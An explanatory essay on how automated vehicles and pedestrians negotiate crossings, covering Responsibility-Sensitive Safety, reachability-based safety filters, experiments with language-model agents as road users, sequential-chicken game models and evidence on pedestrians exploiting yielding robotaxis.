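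### Pedestrians and blocked views

For pedestrians, RSS keeps the same structure but uses different values and adds a rule about priority. On a typical residential street, the pedestrian has priority. On a fast road with a pavement, cars have priority and need not allow for someone on the pavement running out. At a zebra crossing with a traffic light, the light determines who has priority.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of someone standing in a residential street. If she accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows at the same rate, she moves half a metre, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her. For someone running at 10 km/h, they say a car should not enter her path less than about 15 metres ahead of her. The stopping formula with the same values gives only about 5 metres, so the larger figure must have some other basis.

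RSS limits the accidents a car may be *blamed* for, whereas δ limits the chance that a pedestrian is hit at all. In the paper's other example, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. If she steps out while the car can still stop, it must brake, because "right of way is given, not taken". If she steps out too late for it to stop and is hit, the car is not responsible. A car could therefore follow RSS and still drive past impatient pedestrians at full speed, even if it had good evidence that one of them was about to cross.

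A similar choice arises when something blocks a car's view. If the car assumed that every obstacle might hide a road user moving at any possible speed, it could never pull out of a side street. RSS therefore lets it assume a maximum speed for hidden road users, which can depend on the place and on who has priority. For example, the car may assume that a child hidden behind a parked vehicle will not jump into the road.

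Whether any speed is safe can depend on the cap. Suppose a hidden pedestrian is 1.5 metres from the vehicle's path and walks at 1.5 metres per second, the average at unsignalised crosswalks in one study in IEEE's overview. She reaches the path one second after she comes into view. If we ignore the vehicle's length, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h gets past her in time if it is within 13.9 metres when she appears, and can stop if it is more than 23 metres away. At distances in between, it may hit her. This gap disappears only below about 22 km/h. If she runs at 4.6 metres per second, the highest speed in a study of jaywalkers, she reaches the path in a third of a second, before the vehicle has begun to brake. No speed is then low enough, so the vehicle has to keep further away from the parked car or accept some risk.

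### From one company's model to a shared standard

Regulators don't have to accept Mobileye's values, but the idea of writing down what a car may assume has spread. In April 2022, IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the minimum assumptions developers have to consider. For a pedestrian crossing the road, these include upper bounds on her speed, how quickly she changes direction, and her reaction time. The overview gives the bounds as symbols without values, and a companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing the values. The standard is meant to be technology-neutral, so developers can follow it without using RSS.

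IEEE (2026) reports that an approved draft of an amendment covering more scenarios and road users became available in May 2026. The group responsible for it has eight voting members, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia but not Mobileye. According to Mobileye's web page *Responsibility sensitive safety*, an industry alliance in China has approved a standard based on RSS.

The international standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, however, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system, according to the IEEE working group's page, *WG*. A car may make all the required assumptions about a pedestrian and still fail to detect her.

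### Safety filters and the worst-case pedestrian

RSS uses fixed formulas for particular situations, while a safety filter applies the same principle more generally. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter that monitors the actions a planner proposes and changes one only if it would compromise future safety. The planner can pursue its own reward with any of the methods discussed so far.

To do this, the filter needs to know in which states the vehicle can still avoid a collision. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds them by solving a zero-sum game. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance between the two parties minus the smallest acceptable distance, so that a negative margin means failure. The value of a state is

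V(x) = min { g(x), max over the vehicle's actions of [ min over the other party's actions of V(next state) ] }.

V is the smallest margin that would occur if the vehicle did everything it could to avoid a collision and the other party did everything it could to cause one. In any state where V is zero or more, the vehicle can stay safe whatever the other party does. The filter allows the planner's action if V is high enough in the next state. Otherwise it substitutes the safest action, which at a crossing is usually to brake.

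This calculation assumes that the pedestrian has no destination and does not mind being hit. The assumption is unrealistic, but the planner uses it only to determine whether a collision is possible. Wherever a collision remains avoidable, the planner may still expect her to behave like an ordinary person, unlike in the game with fully opposed payoffs.

### The robot that freezes

Even so, a worst-case filter can stop the vehicle altogether. In the intersection example, the vehicle must start braking 13.3 metres from the point of conflict if the pedestrian could still step out, even if she is standing still and waving it on. The vehicle stops, she keeps waiting, and each gets the 40 points for a stand-off.

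Some planners give way even earlier because they block off every place a person could reach. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise this approach in *Deception Game* because it ignores the robot's ability to react in time. Someone who can move at 2 metres per second could cover 6 metres in the three seconds the vehicle needs to arrive, so such a planner would treat the crossing as blocked while the vehicle was still 30 metres away.

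In a crowd, these areas merge until no path is left. *Frozone* (2020) describes the resulting "freezing robot problem", in which a robot halts or moves back and forth indefinitely among pedestrians. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that a robot could predict each person's path perfectly and still freeze if it had no model of how people and robots make room for each other. A vehicle gets moving again by counting on the pedestrian to cooperate, which is dangerous when the other party is not looking, as Sadigh's car showed. But staying frozen is also a problem, because pedestrians learn that they can always go first.

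### Assuming less as evidence arrives

One solution is for the robot to start from the worst case and narrow it as it observes the pedestrian's behaviour. Fisac and colleagues do this with β, the measure of noisy rationality, which they treat as the robot's confidence in its model of the pedestrian. The robot updates β by Bayes' rule after each of her actions. Its predictions stay narrow while she moves as expected, but if she swerves to avoid a coffee spill that the robot does not know about, its confidence falls and the predictions spread out.

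Suppose the vehicle in the running table considers β = 0.01 (erratic) and β = 0.05 (consistent) equally likely. It then estimates a 6% chance that a pedestrian would step in front of it when it was clearly not stopping. Now suppose it has clearly stopped for her, and she unexpectedly waits. Erratic people do that 35% of the time and consistent ones 5%, so the probability of the lower β rises to 88% and the predicted chance of her stepping out rises to 10.5%. Although waiting is cautious, it shows that the model does not explain her well. To bring the estimate below a 1% limit, she would have to act as expected about seven times in a row from the start, and each surprise would cancel the effect of about five of those actions. The vehicle therefore regains caution much faster than it loses it, as it should.

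Hu and colleagues include the vehicle's learning in the worst-case analysis. Their vehicle does not know whether the person crossing is a pedestrian, who can move at up to 2 metres per second, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8. As long as it assigns a type at least 20% probability, it guards against everything that type could do. Below 20%, it ignores the type, but considers it again if the probability rises back to 20%. The reachability game covers both the physical state and the vehicle's belief, so the filter accounts for what the vehicle will soon learn and for the possibility that the other party may try to mislead it.

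They compared four policies in 1,000 simulated crossings each, first with people who fitted the 20% rule and then with people who also took actions typical of types the vehicle gave a probability as low as 5%.

| Policy | Failures, rule holds | Average time (s) | Failures, rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the most probable type | 11% | 4.49 | 16.4% |
| Ignores types that are unlikely at present | 3.1% | 5.20 | 3.7% |
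| Guards against every type throughout | 0% | 6.27 | 0% |
| Guards against plausible types and expects to learn | 0% | 4.73 | 3.3% |

When people followed the rule, the learning filter was as safe as planning for the full worst case and about a quarter faster, but it lost most of its safety advantage over the second policy when people broke the rule.

### When the evidence misleads the filter

This example was small enough to solve almost exactly. For larger ones, developers train neural networks to approximate V, and the guarantee no longer holds automatically. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, tested such a filter with an adversarial person who might be heading for any of nine places. The filter kept the vehicle safe in 94.3% of 1,000 trials, and the vehicle completed the crossing within ten seconds in 99.8%. With a filter trained the same way but without learning,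 the vehicle stayed safe in 77.7% of trials and crossed within ten seconds in 37.6%.

The 37.6% quantifies freezing. The 77.7% is more surprising, because a true worst-case filter should be the safer of the two, as it was in the small example. Errors in the neural approximation may partly explain this. Failures also included leaving the road, so not all were collisions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) reports that filters of the learning kind were also less conservative in driving scenarios taken from Waymo's recordings.

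In 475 of a further 20,000 simulations, the learned model was wrong, and the person did something that the filter had ruled out. Of these runs, 338 (71%) ended in failure, compared with about 0.5% of the other 19,525. So inference seldom failed, but the runs in which it did accounted for more than three quarters of all failures.

Hu responds by training a second program to predict from the starting situation whether inference will be reliable. The vehicle uses the learning filter only if the program predicts that it will be. Otherwise it hands control to a human driver or to a more conservative filter, if it has one. This check excluded about 5% of starting situations and reduced failures from 438 to 107 in 20,000 runs. With very high confidence, at least 99.2% of runs from accepted starts are safe, compared with at least 97.3% without the check. But the check missed some of the cases it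 was meant to catch, since inference had gone wrong in 101 of the 107 remaining failures.

The guarantee also covers only encounters like the simulated ones. It assumes that using the filter does not change how people behave, which is doubtful for pedestrians who meet such vehicles every day. The simulated adversary had learned to move ambiguously so the vehicle could not tell which type it was facing. A real pedestrian rarely has a reason to do that, but one who is looking at her phone could confuse the vehicle in the same way.

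The vehicle's speed determines how badly such an error hurts her. Suppose the filter wrongly rules out that she will cross, and she steps out 8 metres ahead of the vehicle. With the reaction time and braking used above, a vehicle driving at 50 km/h is still travelling at about 48 km/h when it hits her, while one driving at 30 km/h has slowed to about 17 km/h. A cap on speed near people protects her even when the vehicle's prediction about her is completely wrong, so the cap should not depend on what the vehicle has inferred about her.

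## People and AI agents in a pedestrian-vehicle experiment

A safety limit rules out actions that are too dangerous, but often either party could safely go first, and they still have to decide who does. People usually manage this within seconds and without speaking. In the July 2026 preprint that supplied three of the four cells in the running table, Yang and colleagues tried to measure how people do it and to build AI agents that do the same. They argue that people rely on social norms, meaning unspoken shared expectations, and that a machine cannot learn these from rewards or recordings alone. That claim challenges most of the methods described so far.

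### A crossing played with two keys

The 96 participants played in 32 groups of three. In each trial, one person controlled a pedestrian on a screen and another controlled a vehicle, and both moved along straight paths towards the same point. They could only speed up, slow down or hold their speed. In the balanced starting condition, the pedestrian started 15 metres from the point, moving at 1.5 metres per second, and the vehicle started 30 metres from it, moving at 3 metres per second, so they would collide after ten seconds if neither changed speed.

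Players were scored as in the running table, but each also lost about 17 points for every second spent changing speed, up to the 50 points they started with. A pair therefore did best when one player held a steady speed and the other accelerated past. For example, a pedestrian who accelerated for one second reached her top speed and finished with 83 points. The vehicle finished with 50, so the pair's total was 133.

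The third member of each group meanwhile played against a program that could be yielding, neutral or aggressive, and no player knew whether their opponent was a person. The experiment produced 3,456 games between people. The researchers rotated partners to stop players from learning about each other, but each person still played the same two others 36 times apiece. Average scores in the games between people ranged from 13 points in the worst group to 64 in the best. Because the groups differed so much, the games provide much less evidence than 3,456 independent games would.

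Participants received between 75 and 150 yuan depending on how their total score ranked, so a player could benefit from lowering another's score. This undermines Yang and colleagues' reason for excluding hostile motives from their measure of concern, which is that nobody in the task benefits from lowering the other's reward. If they ranked all 96 people together, a partner was only one of 95 rivals, and her points hardly affected a player's rank. If they ranked people within each group of three, a player trying to beat the average of the other two would act roughly as if λ were −0.5. In the running table, that raises the risk at which the vehicle should wait from 29% to 69%. Yang and colleagues do not specify in the preprint which ranking they used.

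### Predictability, concern and advantage

The researchers sorted the games by the pair's combined score. In the best games, one player held a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In weaker ones, both accelerated before one or both braked. The researchers identified three principles that separated good games from bad ones.

*Outcome predictability* means that both players can tell early how the encounter will end. A neural network takes the last second of movement and estimates the probability of three outcomes: the pedestrian passes first, the vehicle passes first, or they collide. The uncertainty at that moment is the entropy

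h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% have an entropy of 1.37 bits, while 90%, 8% and 2% have 0.54. In the best games, the entropy summed over the whole game was usually below 5.27. In games that ended in a collision, the entropy stayed high until late. The 5.27 figure has no meaning outside this experiment because the researchers smooth the network's probabilities heavily, which would turn 90%, 8% and 2% into about 52%, 28% and 20%.

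*Value alignment* means that the two players' SVO angles add up to about 90°. This is desirable in theory because players whose angles add up to exactly 90° agree about who should go first. For example, if the vehicle has λ = 2 (63°) and the pedestrian has λ = 0.5 (27°), the vehicle maximises r₁ + 2r₂ and the pedestrian maximises r₂ + ½r₁, which is half of the same total. The two totals are proportional for any two angles between 0° and 90° that add up to 90°, because their tangents multiply to 1.

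But the experiment calculates these angles from speeds, not from choices between rewards. For each player at time t,

- reward to self = exp(αs/t) × exp(αv − m);
- reward to the other = exp(α′s′/t);
- SVO angle = arctan(reward to the other / reward to self).

Here s is the distance the player has travelled, v is the player's current speed, and m is the average human speed. Primes mark the other player's values. The factor α is 2 for the pedestrian and 1 for the vehicle, which puts their speeds on one scale. The distances cancel when we multiply the tangents of the two angles, so the angles add to 90° exactly when the two scaled speeds average m.

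If m is 3, the angles add up to 90° for a vehicle at 4 metres per second and a pedestrian at 1, which counts as 2. They also add up to 90° for a vehicle at 3 and a pedestrian at 1.5, but this pair will collide if they started level and neither changes speed. The sum distinguishes games in which both players rush from games in which both hold back. It is a poor measure of concern for the other player, since a pedestrian who slows down out of fear will appear altruistic.

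*Advantage awareness* means that whoever has the advantage goes first. The researchers created advantages by changing the starting positions and speeds. With a better position, the pedestrian would arrive after 9.3 seconds and the vehicle after 10.7. With a better speed, the pedestrian would arrive after 8.3 seconds and the vehicle after 12.5. Position had more effect on the outcome despite the smaller gap in arrival times, perhaps because a player could make up the difference in speed in a fifth of a second but could not remove a head start as easily.

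### Why the vehicle usually went first

The researchers also count a smaller collision penalty as an advantage, and use it to explain why the vehicle went first more often from an equal start. In the running table's random equilibrium, by contrast, the pedestrian goes in 57% of the meetings where only one party does.

That equilibrium requires each party to know exactly how likely the other is to go. Suppose instead that each considers the other equally likely to go or wait. For the vehicle, going is worth 0 and waiting 45. For the pedestrian, going is worth −25 and waiting 45, so she has more reason to wait. With β = 0.05, the vehicle goes about 10% of the time and the pedestrian about 3%. This simple model correctly predicts that the vehicle goes more often, and suggests how a habit of letting it go first could begin.

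This does not mean that a vehicle should adopt the habit. The AI agents were instructed that a vehicle could be more assertive because it had less to lose, and that a pedestrian should be more yielding. On a real street, a driver who hits a pedestrian is usually in far less physical danger than the pedestrian. Under this principle, a vehicle would have a stronger claim to go first the more dangerous it is to the pedestrian. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, by contrast, gives pedestrians priority on a typical residential street.

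### Language models as road users

Yang and colleagues next tested five lightweight language models, which were too slow to play live. The researchers chose 6,924 moments, split equally among those when a person sped up, slowed down or held speed. At each moment, a model took over for two seconds and set a new target speed every half second, while the other player moved as recorded. The same kind of neural network then estimated the chances of a collision and of the model's side passing first.

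The table compares each model with the people it replaced, first with a neutral description of the task and then with instructions based on the three principles.

| Model | Neutral prompt: collision risk | Neutral prompt: goes first | Norm prompt: collision risk | Norm prompt: goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | higher | no more often | lower | about as often |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | higher | no more often | lower | about as often |
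| Llama-4-Maverick | higher | no more often | lower | about as often |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | higher | more often | no higher | more often |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | lower | less often | lower | less often |

With the neutral prompt, DeepSeek held its speed at two thirds of the decision points, twice as often as people did, and Doubao braked at only a tenth of them. GPT became safer by giving way. The norm prompt reduced how often GPT went first, but by less than the other prompts did.

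The test probably exaggerates the danger of acting differently from the original player, because a recording cannot brake in response. Because of the heavy smoothing, we can use the estimated risks to rank the models but not to work out how often they would crash.

Two other prompts were less successful. One asked the model to predict the other player's movement before choosing its own. This idea comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), which studied a game where both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. GPT-4 failed to take turns with a partner who alternated, but it coordinated better when asked to predict the partner's choice first. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this prompt also made people more likely to think they were playing with a human. At the crossing,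 it hardly changed what the models did, possibly because a partner who alternates is easy to predict, whereas what a pedestrian does in the next second depends on what the vehicle does in the meantime. The other prompt told the models to fear collisions more than they wanted to pass first. They became safer but went first less often than people.

Besides the principles, the norm prompt included both players' SVO angles, their sum and the accumulated entropy for every frame, and whether the model's starting position and speed gave it an advantage. The other prompts had none of this, so part of the improvement may come from the extra information, or from advice such as braking when both sides are rushing late in the game. The researchers also tested the principles separately with DeepSeek. Each one reduced the estimated collision risk, and all three together reduced it most. Including who had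 the advantage made little difference against recordings, but it raised scores when an agent played against a copy of itself, because it gave identical agents different roles. Without a rule that assigns roles, two copies can get stuck, like the two identical cautious cars that Ren and colleagues simulated.

The same prompt can affect models differently. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) had two 2025 models control pairs of merging cars that could react to each other throughout. OpenAI's o3 never collided in 110 merges, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro collided in 25% of them, compared with 2.8% for people. When both cars got through, Gemini left the same average gap as people, about 3.8 metres, so the average gap alone would not reveal its higher collision rate. Removing the instruction to behave like a human cut Gemini's collision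 rate to 15% but raised o3's from 0 to 1.8%.

Mohammad and colleagues also found that people were less likely to go first in a faster car than in a slower one with the same projected lead at the merge. The faster car starts further back, so this agrees with the stronger effect of position at the crossing. Neither model reproduced the pattern with the standard prompt.

Results from these models may not apply to stronger ones. Even among older models, coordination varied widely. *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that in repeated games like the one Akata and colleagues used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination with a copy of itself, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

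### Live games with people

For the live test, Yang and colleagues trained small neural networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each of the four prompts. Twenty-four new participants each played 18 games against each of these fast copies, rather than against a language model. All the participants believed the pairing worked as in the first experiment.

The agent with the norm prompt and its human partner together scored nearly four times as much as the neutral agent and its partner, and 43% more than pairs of people. The approximate averages below are calculated from the reported ratios and the participants' individual scores.

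| Player | Its own score | Human partner's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral agent | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Agent that predicts first | 47 | 31 | 79 |
| Another person | 42 | 42 | 83 |
| Agent that fears collisions | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Agent with norms | 51 | 68 | 119 |

The fourfold improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the neutral agent did far worse than a person. The 43% gain is the more useful comparison. Both sides shared in it, but the human partner gained more than the agent did, which suggests that the agent often gave way.

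But the agent that was simply averse to collisions achieved almost two thirds of the improvement over human pairs without any of the three principles. The researchers did not test an agent that held a steady speed and always let the person pass. Such an agent could in principle have scored more than 119 points, since a pair earns 133 when one player accelerates past the other from a level start. The best group of people also scored higher than the norm agent, at about 128 points per pair.

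Nobody knew they were playing an AI agent, so the experiment does not show how people would treat a vehicle they recognised as automated. A point on a screen is also a weak substitute for being physically present in traffic, because players had perfect information about position and speed, nobody could get hurt, and the vehicle's top speed was only 22 km/h.

### Can rewards and recordings teach a norm?

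To test whether an agent could learn the norms by imitation, Yang and colleagues trained four more networks on people's decisions. One learned from all the games, and the others from progressively better selections. The agents then played 1,000 games in each pairing and role. None of the imitators matched the norm agent, and the one trained only on the best games did worse than the one trained on all of them. The researchers attribute this to its training games, which included no recoveries from a bad start. This is plausible, but that network also had fewer examples to learn from, and the researchers did not test imitators trained on equal amounts of data.

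They also trained two agents by reinforcement learning, one rewarded mainly for its own score and the other given additional rewards for following the norms. The estimated collision probability settled at about 15% for the first and 5% for the second. The first agent still earned a fairly high score, but its partners did badly. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the norms, because the second agent was also rewarded for both players' combined welfare, which corresponds to the altruism weight λ, and its collision weight was twice as large. An agent with only those two changes might have done nearly as well.

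The researchers conclude that neither imitation nor task rewards alone can recover the norms. The running table supports the claim about rewards, because its payoffs don't determine which of the two pure equilibria people expect. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) defines a convention as a choice between such equilibria. In its simulated traffic, agents that learned only from rewards settled on driving on either the left or the right, and they did badly when they joined a group that drove on the opposite side.

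The claim about recordings is much weaker. Yang and colleagues derived their principles by studying recordings, so the recordings must contain the relevant information. In their experiments, small networks failed to learn it by copying the recorded behavior. Yang and colleagues did not test inverse reinforcement learning, and their own agent shows that a reward function can include norms.

Combining rewards with recordings may also work where neither is enough alone. In the traffic game, Lerer and Peysakhovich added a few observations of the existing group to reward-based training, and the agents usually learned the right convention without anyone describing it to them. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) applies the same idea to driving, combining about 60 years of simulated practice against copies of the same agent with 30 minutes of recorded human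 driving. The resulting agents coordinate markedly better with recorded human trajectories. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards agents for staying close to a model of human driving. The agents in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) learned without human data. They crossed intersections without collisions in specially constructed tests, but on standard benchmarks they relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. Nobody has compared these methods with written norms at the same crossing.

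Sometimes counting how often pedestrians go would be enough to decide whether the vehicle should go, without any theory of norms. If recordings showed that pedestrians who start level with a vehicle go in 20% of meetings, the vehicle should go under the table's payoffs, because 20% is below the 28.6% threshold. With the 10,000-point collision penalty, it should go only if fewer than about 0.6% of pedestrians break the norm and step out. The 3,456 games covered nine starting conditions, or 384 games each. Even if nobody had broken the norm in one of those conditions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%, which is above the 0.6% limit.

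## Cars that always yield and how pedestrians respond

In the running table, a vehicle that always waits gets 50 points in every meeting and never the 100 for passing first, because a pedestrian who knows it will wait always goes. Norms about who should go first cannot help the vehicle once pedestrians learn that it stops whatever they do.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) used game theory to study this problem at crosswalks. According to *Driving change*, a UC Santa Cruz article about the research, the pedestrian in the model yields to a conventional car but crosses in front of a self-driving one, because she knows it will not be drunk or distracted and will follow the law.

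The running table shows why reliability has this effect. With a collision loss of 10,000 points, the pedestrian is better off going only if the chance that the vehicle won't stop is below about 0.6%. She therefore does better to wait for a human driver who fails to stop once in 100 meetings, but to go ahead of an automated car that fails once in 1,000.

Millard-Ball saw both good and bad in this. According to UC Santa Cruz's summary of the findings, pedestrians could act with impunity, which might encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking, but slow journeys through cities might put people off automated cars. Two years earlier, in the guest post *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050.

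In a single meeting, a vehicle that yields only transfers 50 points to the pedestrian. Gridlock requires a steady stream of people. Suppose that pedestrians arrive at random, at an average rate of a per second, and never wait, and that the vehicle needs five seconds in which nobody steps out. Its average wait in seconds is then

(e⁵ᵃ − 1 − 5a) / a.

| Pedestrians per minute | Average wait |
|---|---|
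| 6 | 1.5 seconds |
| 12 | 3.6 seconds |
| 30 | 17 seconds |
| 60 | 2 minutes 22 seconds |

A vehicle that always yields therefore loses little time on a quiet street but can hardly move on a crowded one.

### Sequential chicken and the credible threat

The "sequential chicken" model comes from Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, a project based largely at the University of Leeds. Two players approach a crossing point along rows of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Every turn costs them time, and a collision costs both much more. The value of being y and x squares away is the value of a small game whose outcomes are the next positions:

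| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle slow** | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| **Vehicle fast** | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

A computer solves these games by working backwards from the crossing point. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes the solution for two players who start equally far from that point. Each player rarely slows at first, but the chance of slowing on any one turn rises towards one half as they get closer. Once one slows and the other does not, it is settled who crosses first, and both move fast.

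Near the end, the players toss coins to choose whether to slow down or speed up, because neither can stop. They stay level if both make the same choice, so each wants to do the opposite of the other. If they tossed coins on each of the last five turns, they would still be level in 1 meeting out of 32.

Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal, the best strategy for both sides includes some chance of a collision. In *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) draw the practical lesson that a perfectly safe vehicle that always yields will make no progress, so it needs a "credible threat" of collision.

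This lesson depends heavily on the assumptions. Real vehicles can stop, and traffic law often gives one side priority, so the two sides don't need to choose at random. In the running table, the vehicle even does better by always yielding than when both sides choose at random.

A threat is useful only if pedestrians know about it and respond. In the table, a vehicle known to go slightly more than 23% of the time would make every attentive pedestrian wait, and would average about 54 points. But if one pedestrian in ten didn't notice the vehicle and walked out anyway, its average would fall to 50, the same as if it always yielded, and it would hit someone in 2.3% of its meetings with pedestrians.

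A smaller threat can work over several turns, because a vehicle that sees the pedestrian slow down can then drive on. If she would lose 10,000 points in a collision, a threat just above 0.6% is enough. If one pedestrian in ten is unaware of the vehicle, it would still hit someone about once in 1,700 meetings, and the victims would be people who had not tried to take advantage of it.

Camara and colleagues look for deterrents milder than a collision, such as the horns and water jets mentioned in their 2018 paper. In *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021) favour using the discomfort people feel when something enters their personal space. They argue that without such a substitute, policymakers would have to tolerate occasional deliberate collisions or risk cars making no progress.

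The discomfort would deter the pedestrian in the running table only if it outweighed the 50 points she gains by going first. So it would deter people with little reason to hurry, but not those who are late. A car that stops uncomfortably close also frightens people who have the right to cross.

### From a board game to a real vehicle

The 2018 experiment tried to measure how people trade time against the risk of a collision. Sixteen people in eight pairs played sequential chicken as a board game, starting ten squares from the intersection and choosing their speeds in secret. Each pair played three games as if commuting to work, then three for chocolates. In the chocolate games, the first to pass got two chocolates and the second got one, but neither got any if they collided. More collisions happened in these games. In both versions, the players' choices fitted a collision penalty of about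 zero, so the players seemed to care only about time.

Camara and Fox (2020) report that 11% of participants in a second laboratory study departed from the model's best strategy. Participants again valued saving time more than avoiding a collision, which the researchers attribute to the safety of the setting.

People were much more careful in virtual reality. In the first of three experiments by Camara and colleagues in 2021, 11 people wearing headsets walked across a virtual road as a car approached at 30 km/h. The car could slow to 15 km/h but never stopped. Participants crossed first in only 6 of 55 meetings. In the second experiment, nine people crossed first in 12 of 130. The third used a smaller vehicle that could slow to 4 km/h, and six people crossed first in 30 of 88 (34%).

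The researchers attribute that increase to the vehicle's lower speed. The increase agrees with Millard-Ball's argument, since people went more often when the vehicle gave way more. But the third experiment also changed the setting from a road to a park, and six people are too few to separate the effects.

Soni and Fox tested the model with a real vehicle, a one-person electric car with a top speed of 0.2 metres per second. They asked 27 people to cross its path 20 times each, taking small steps so that they also moved slowly. A passenger could stop the car at any moment. The car and pedestrian were on course to collide in 572 observations, and the pedestrian went first in 57% of them.

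That percentage is weak evidence of who usually wins, because the experimenter moved the car's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and further away after she lost. How people yielded is better evidence. As the model predicted, they became more likely to yield as they approached, but within the last metre they almost always yielded, while the model predicted they would do so only half the time.

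The model best fitted the participants' behaviour when it treated a collision as equivalent to a three-second delay. Soni and Fox would expect the equivalent delay in real traffic to be something like millions of seconds. They suggest that the participants trusted the passenger to intervene or that the model counted a near miss as a collision. Three of the 540 crossings ended in an emergency stop. The participants in those crossings said they had deliberately tested the passenger's reactions and would not have been so aggressive without that protection.

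Nobody should program a car with the collision penalties estimated in these experiments. Camara, Dickinson and Merat (2019), in *Towards game theoretic AV controllers*, estimated that people in virtual reality valued avoiding a collision as much as saving 0.16 seconds. The 2021 experiments put the collision penalty at 330 units and the value of time at zero, and the researchers acknowledge that their data might not distinguish 330 from an unlimited penalty. The estimates vary with how much danger people feel, and a safe experiment has to remove that danger.

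Pedestrians don't always cross more readily in front of automated cars. In the simulator study *Vehicle pedestrian interactions at uncontrolled locations* (2022), they were less likely to cross in front of the automated vehicle than the human-driven one, apparently because the two moved differently.

### Do people exploit cooperative machines?

These experiments do not show whether people treat a machine worse than they would treat a person who behaved the same way. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this with games played once for small sums of money. Participants knew whether they faced another person or an AI agent, and the AI agent imitated human choices.

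In the study's version of chicken, both players got 70 points if both cooperated and nothing if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 20 and the other got 100. Of the 204 participants, 69% cooperated with a person and 56% with a machine, though about as many expected a person to cooperate (67%) as expected a machine to (70%). If the other player cooperates 70% of the time, cooperating earns 55 points on average and refusing earns 70. Participants were thus more willing to give up those 15 points for a person than for a machine.

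The difference was larger in a trust game, where the second player already knew that the first had cooperated. The second player could return the favour, giving both 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. When the first player was a person, 75% of second players returned the favour, but only 34% did when it was a machine. People reported feeling guilty about exploiting other people but not machines.

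Another game tested whether people wanted to beat the machine. Players who refused to cooperate with a cooperative partner scored higher than the partner, but lower than they would have by cooperating. Cooperation with people and with machines did not differ significantly, so personal gain explains the earlier results better than a wish to win.

This supports part of Millard-Ball's argument, but a pedestrian at a crossing can be injured and may care about delaying the robotaxi's passengers. Even in the chicken game, most participants cooperated with the machine. The effect also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 earlier participants in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with machines than with people, while the Japanese participants treated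 both alike.

### Minibuses and robotaxis on the street

The clearest reports of exploitation come from trials of automated minibuses. Camara and colleagues describe a minibus service in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, whose vehicles stopped for any obstacle. Some pedestrians learned this and stepped out deliberately, sometimes for fun. In their 2021 paper, they put the frequency at about once every three hours. Even if each incident delayed a minibus by a minute, the minibuses would have lost only about 0.6% of their operating time.

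Robotaxis have also been criticized for failing to yield. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports on a test by the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. Fowler recorded more than a dozen times when cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove past as he tried to cross. The test shows that these cars did not always stop, but one person's results at one crossing cannot establish how often the whole fleet yields.

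A year later, the Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported that Waymo had made its cars more assertive. Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, said the company wants them to be "confidently assertive". One pedestrian described a car that began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. The car yielded, but it left him less room and lost less time than if it had waited for him to reach the kerb.

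According to EVMagz's *Waymo robotaxis shift to more assertive driving style confirmed by Alphabet unit*, Ludwick said that a main aim of the more assertive driving was to stop the cars disrupting traffic. Pedestrians taking advantage of the cars could have contributed to this disruption, but so could hesitation at junctions or behind parked vans. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* quotes the newspaper's comparison of Waymo to a "nice guy who's tired of being taken advantage of", which is a journalist's image and not evidence about pedestrians. The blog also criticises Waymo for treating its good safety record as room to experiment.

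Waymo (2026) reports 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Its safety analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles by October 2026. In Mass Transit's *Waymo, meet Pittsburgh* (2026), Erick Guerra of the University of Pennsylvania says the comparison should be with professional drivers in new vehicles, who crash less than the average driver. Guerra still thinks Waymo appears to be safer overall.

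Low injury figures do not contradict Fowler's test, because a car that brakes quickly and reliably can drive past many waiting pedestrians without hitting them. Its crash record therefore does not show whether it yields when it should.

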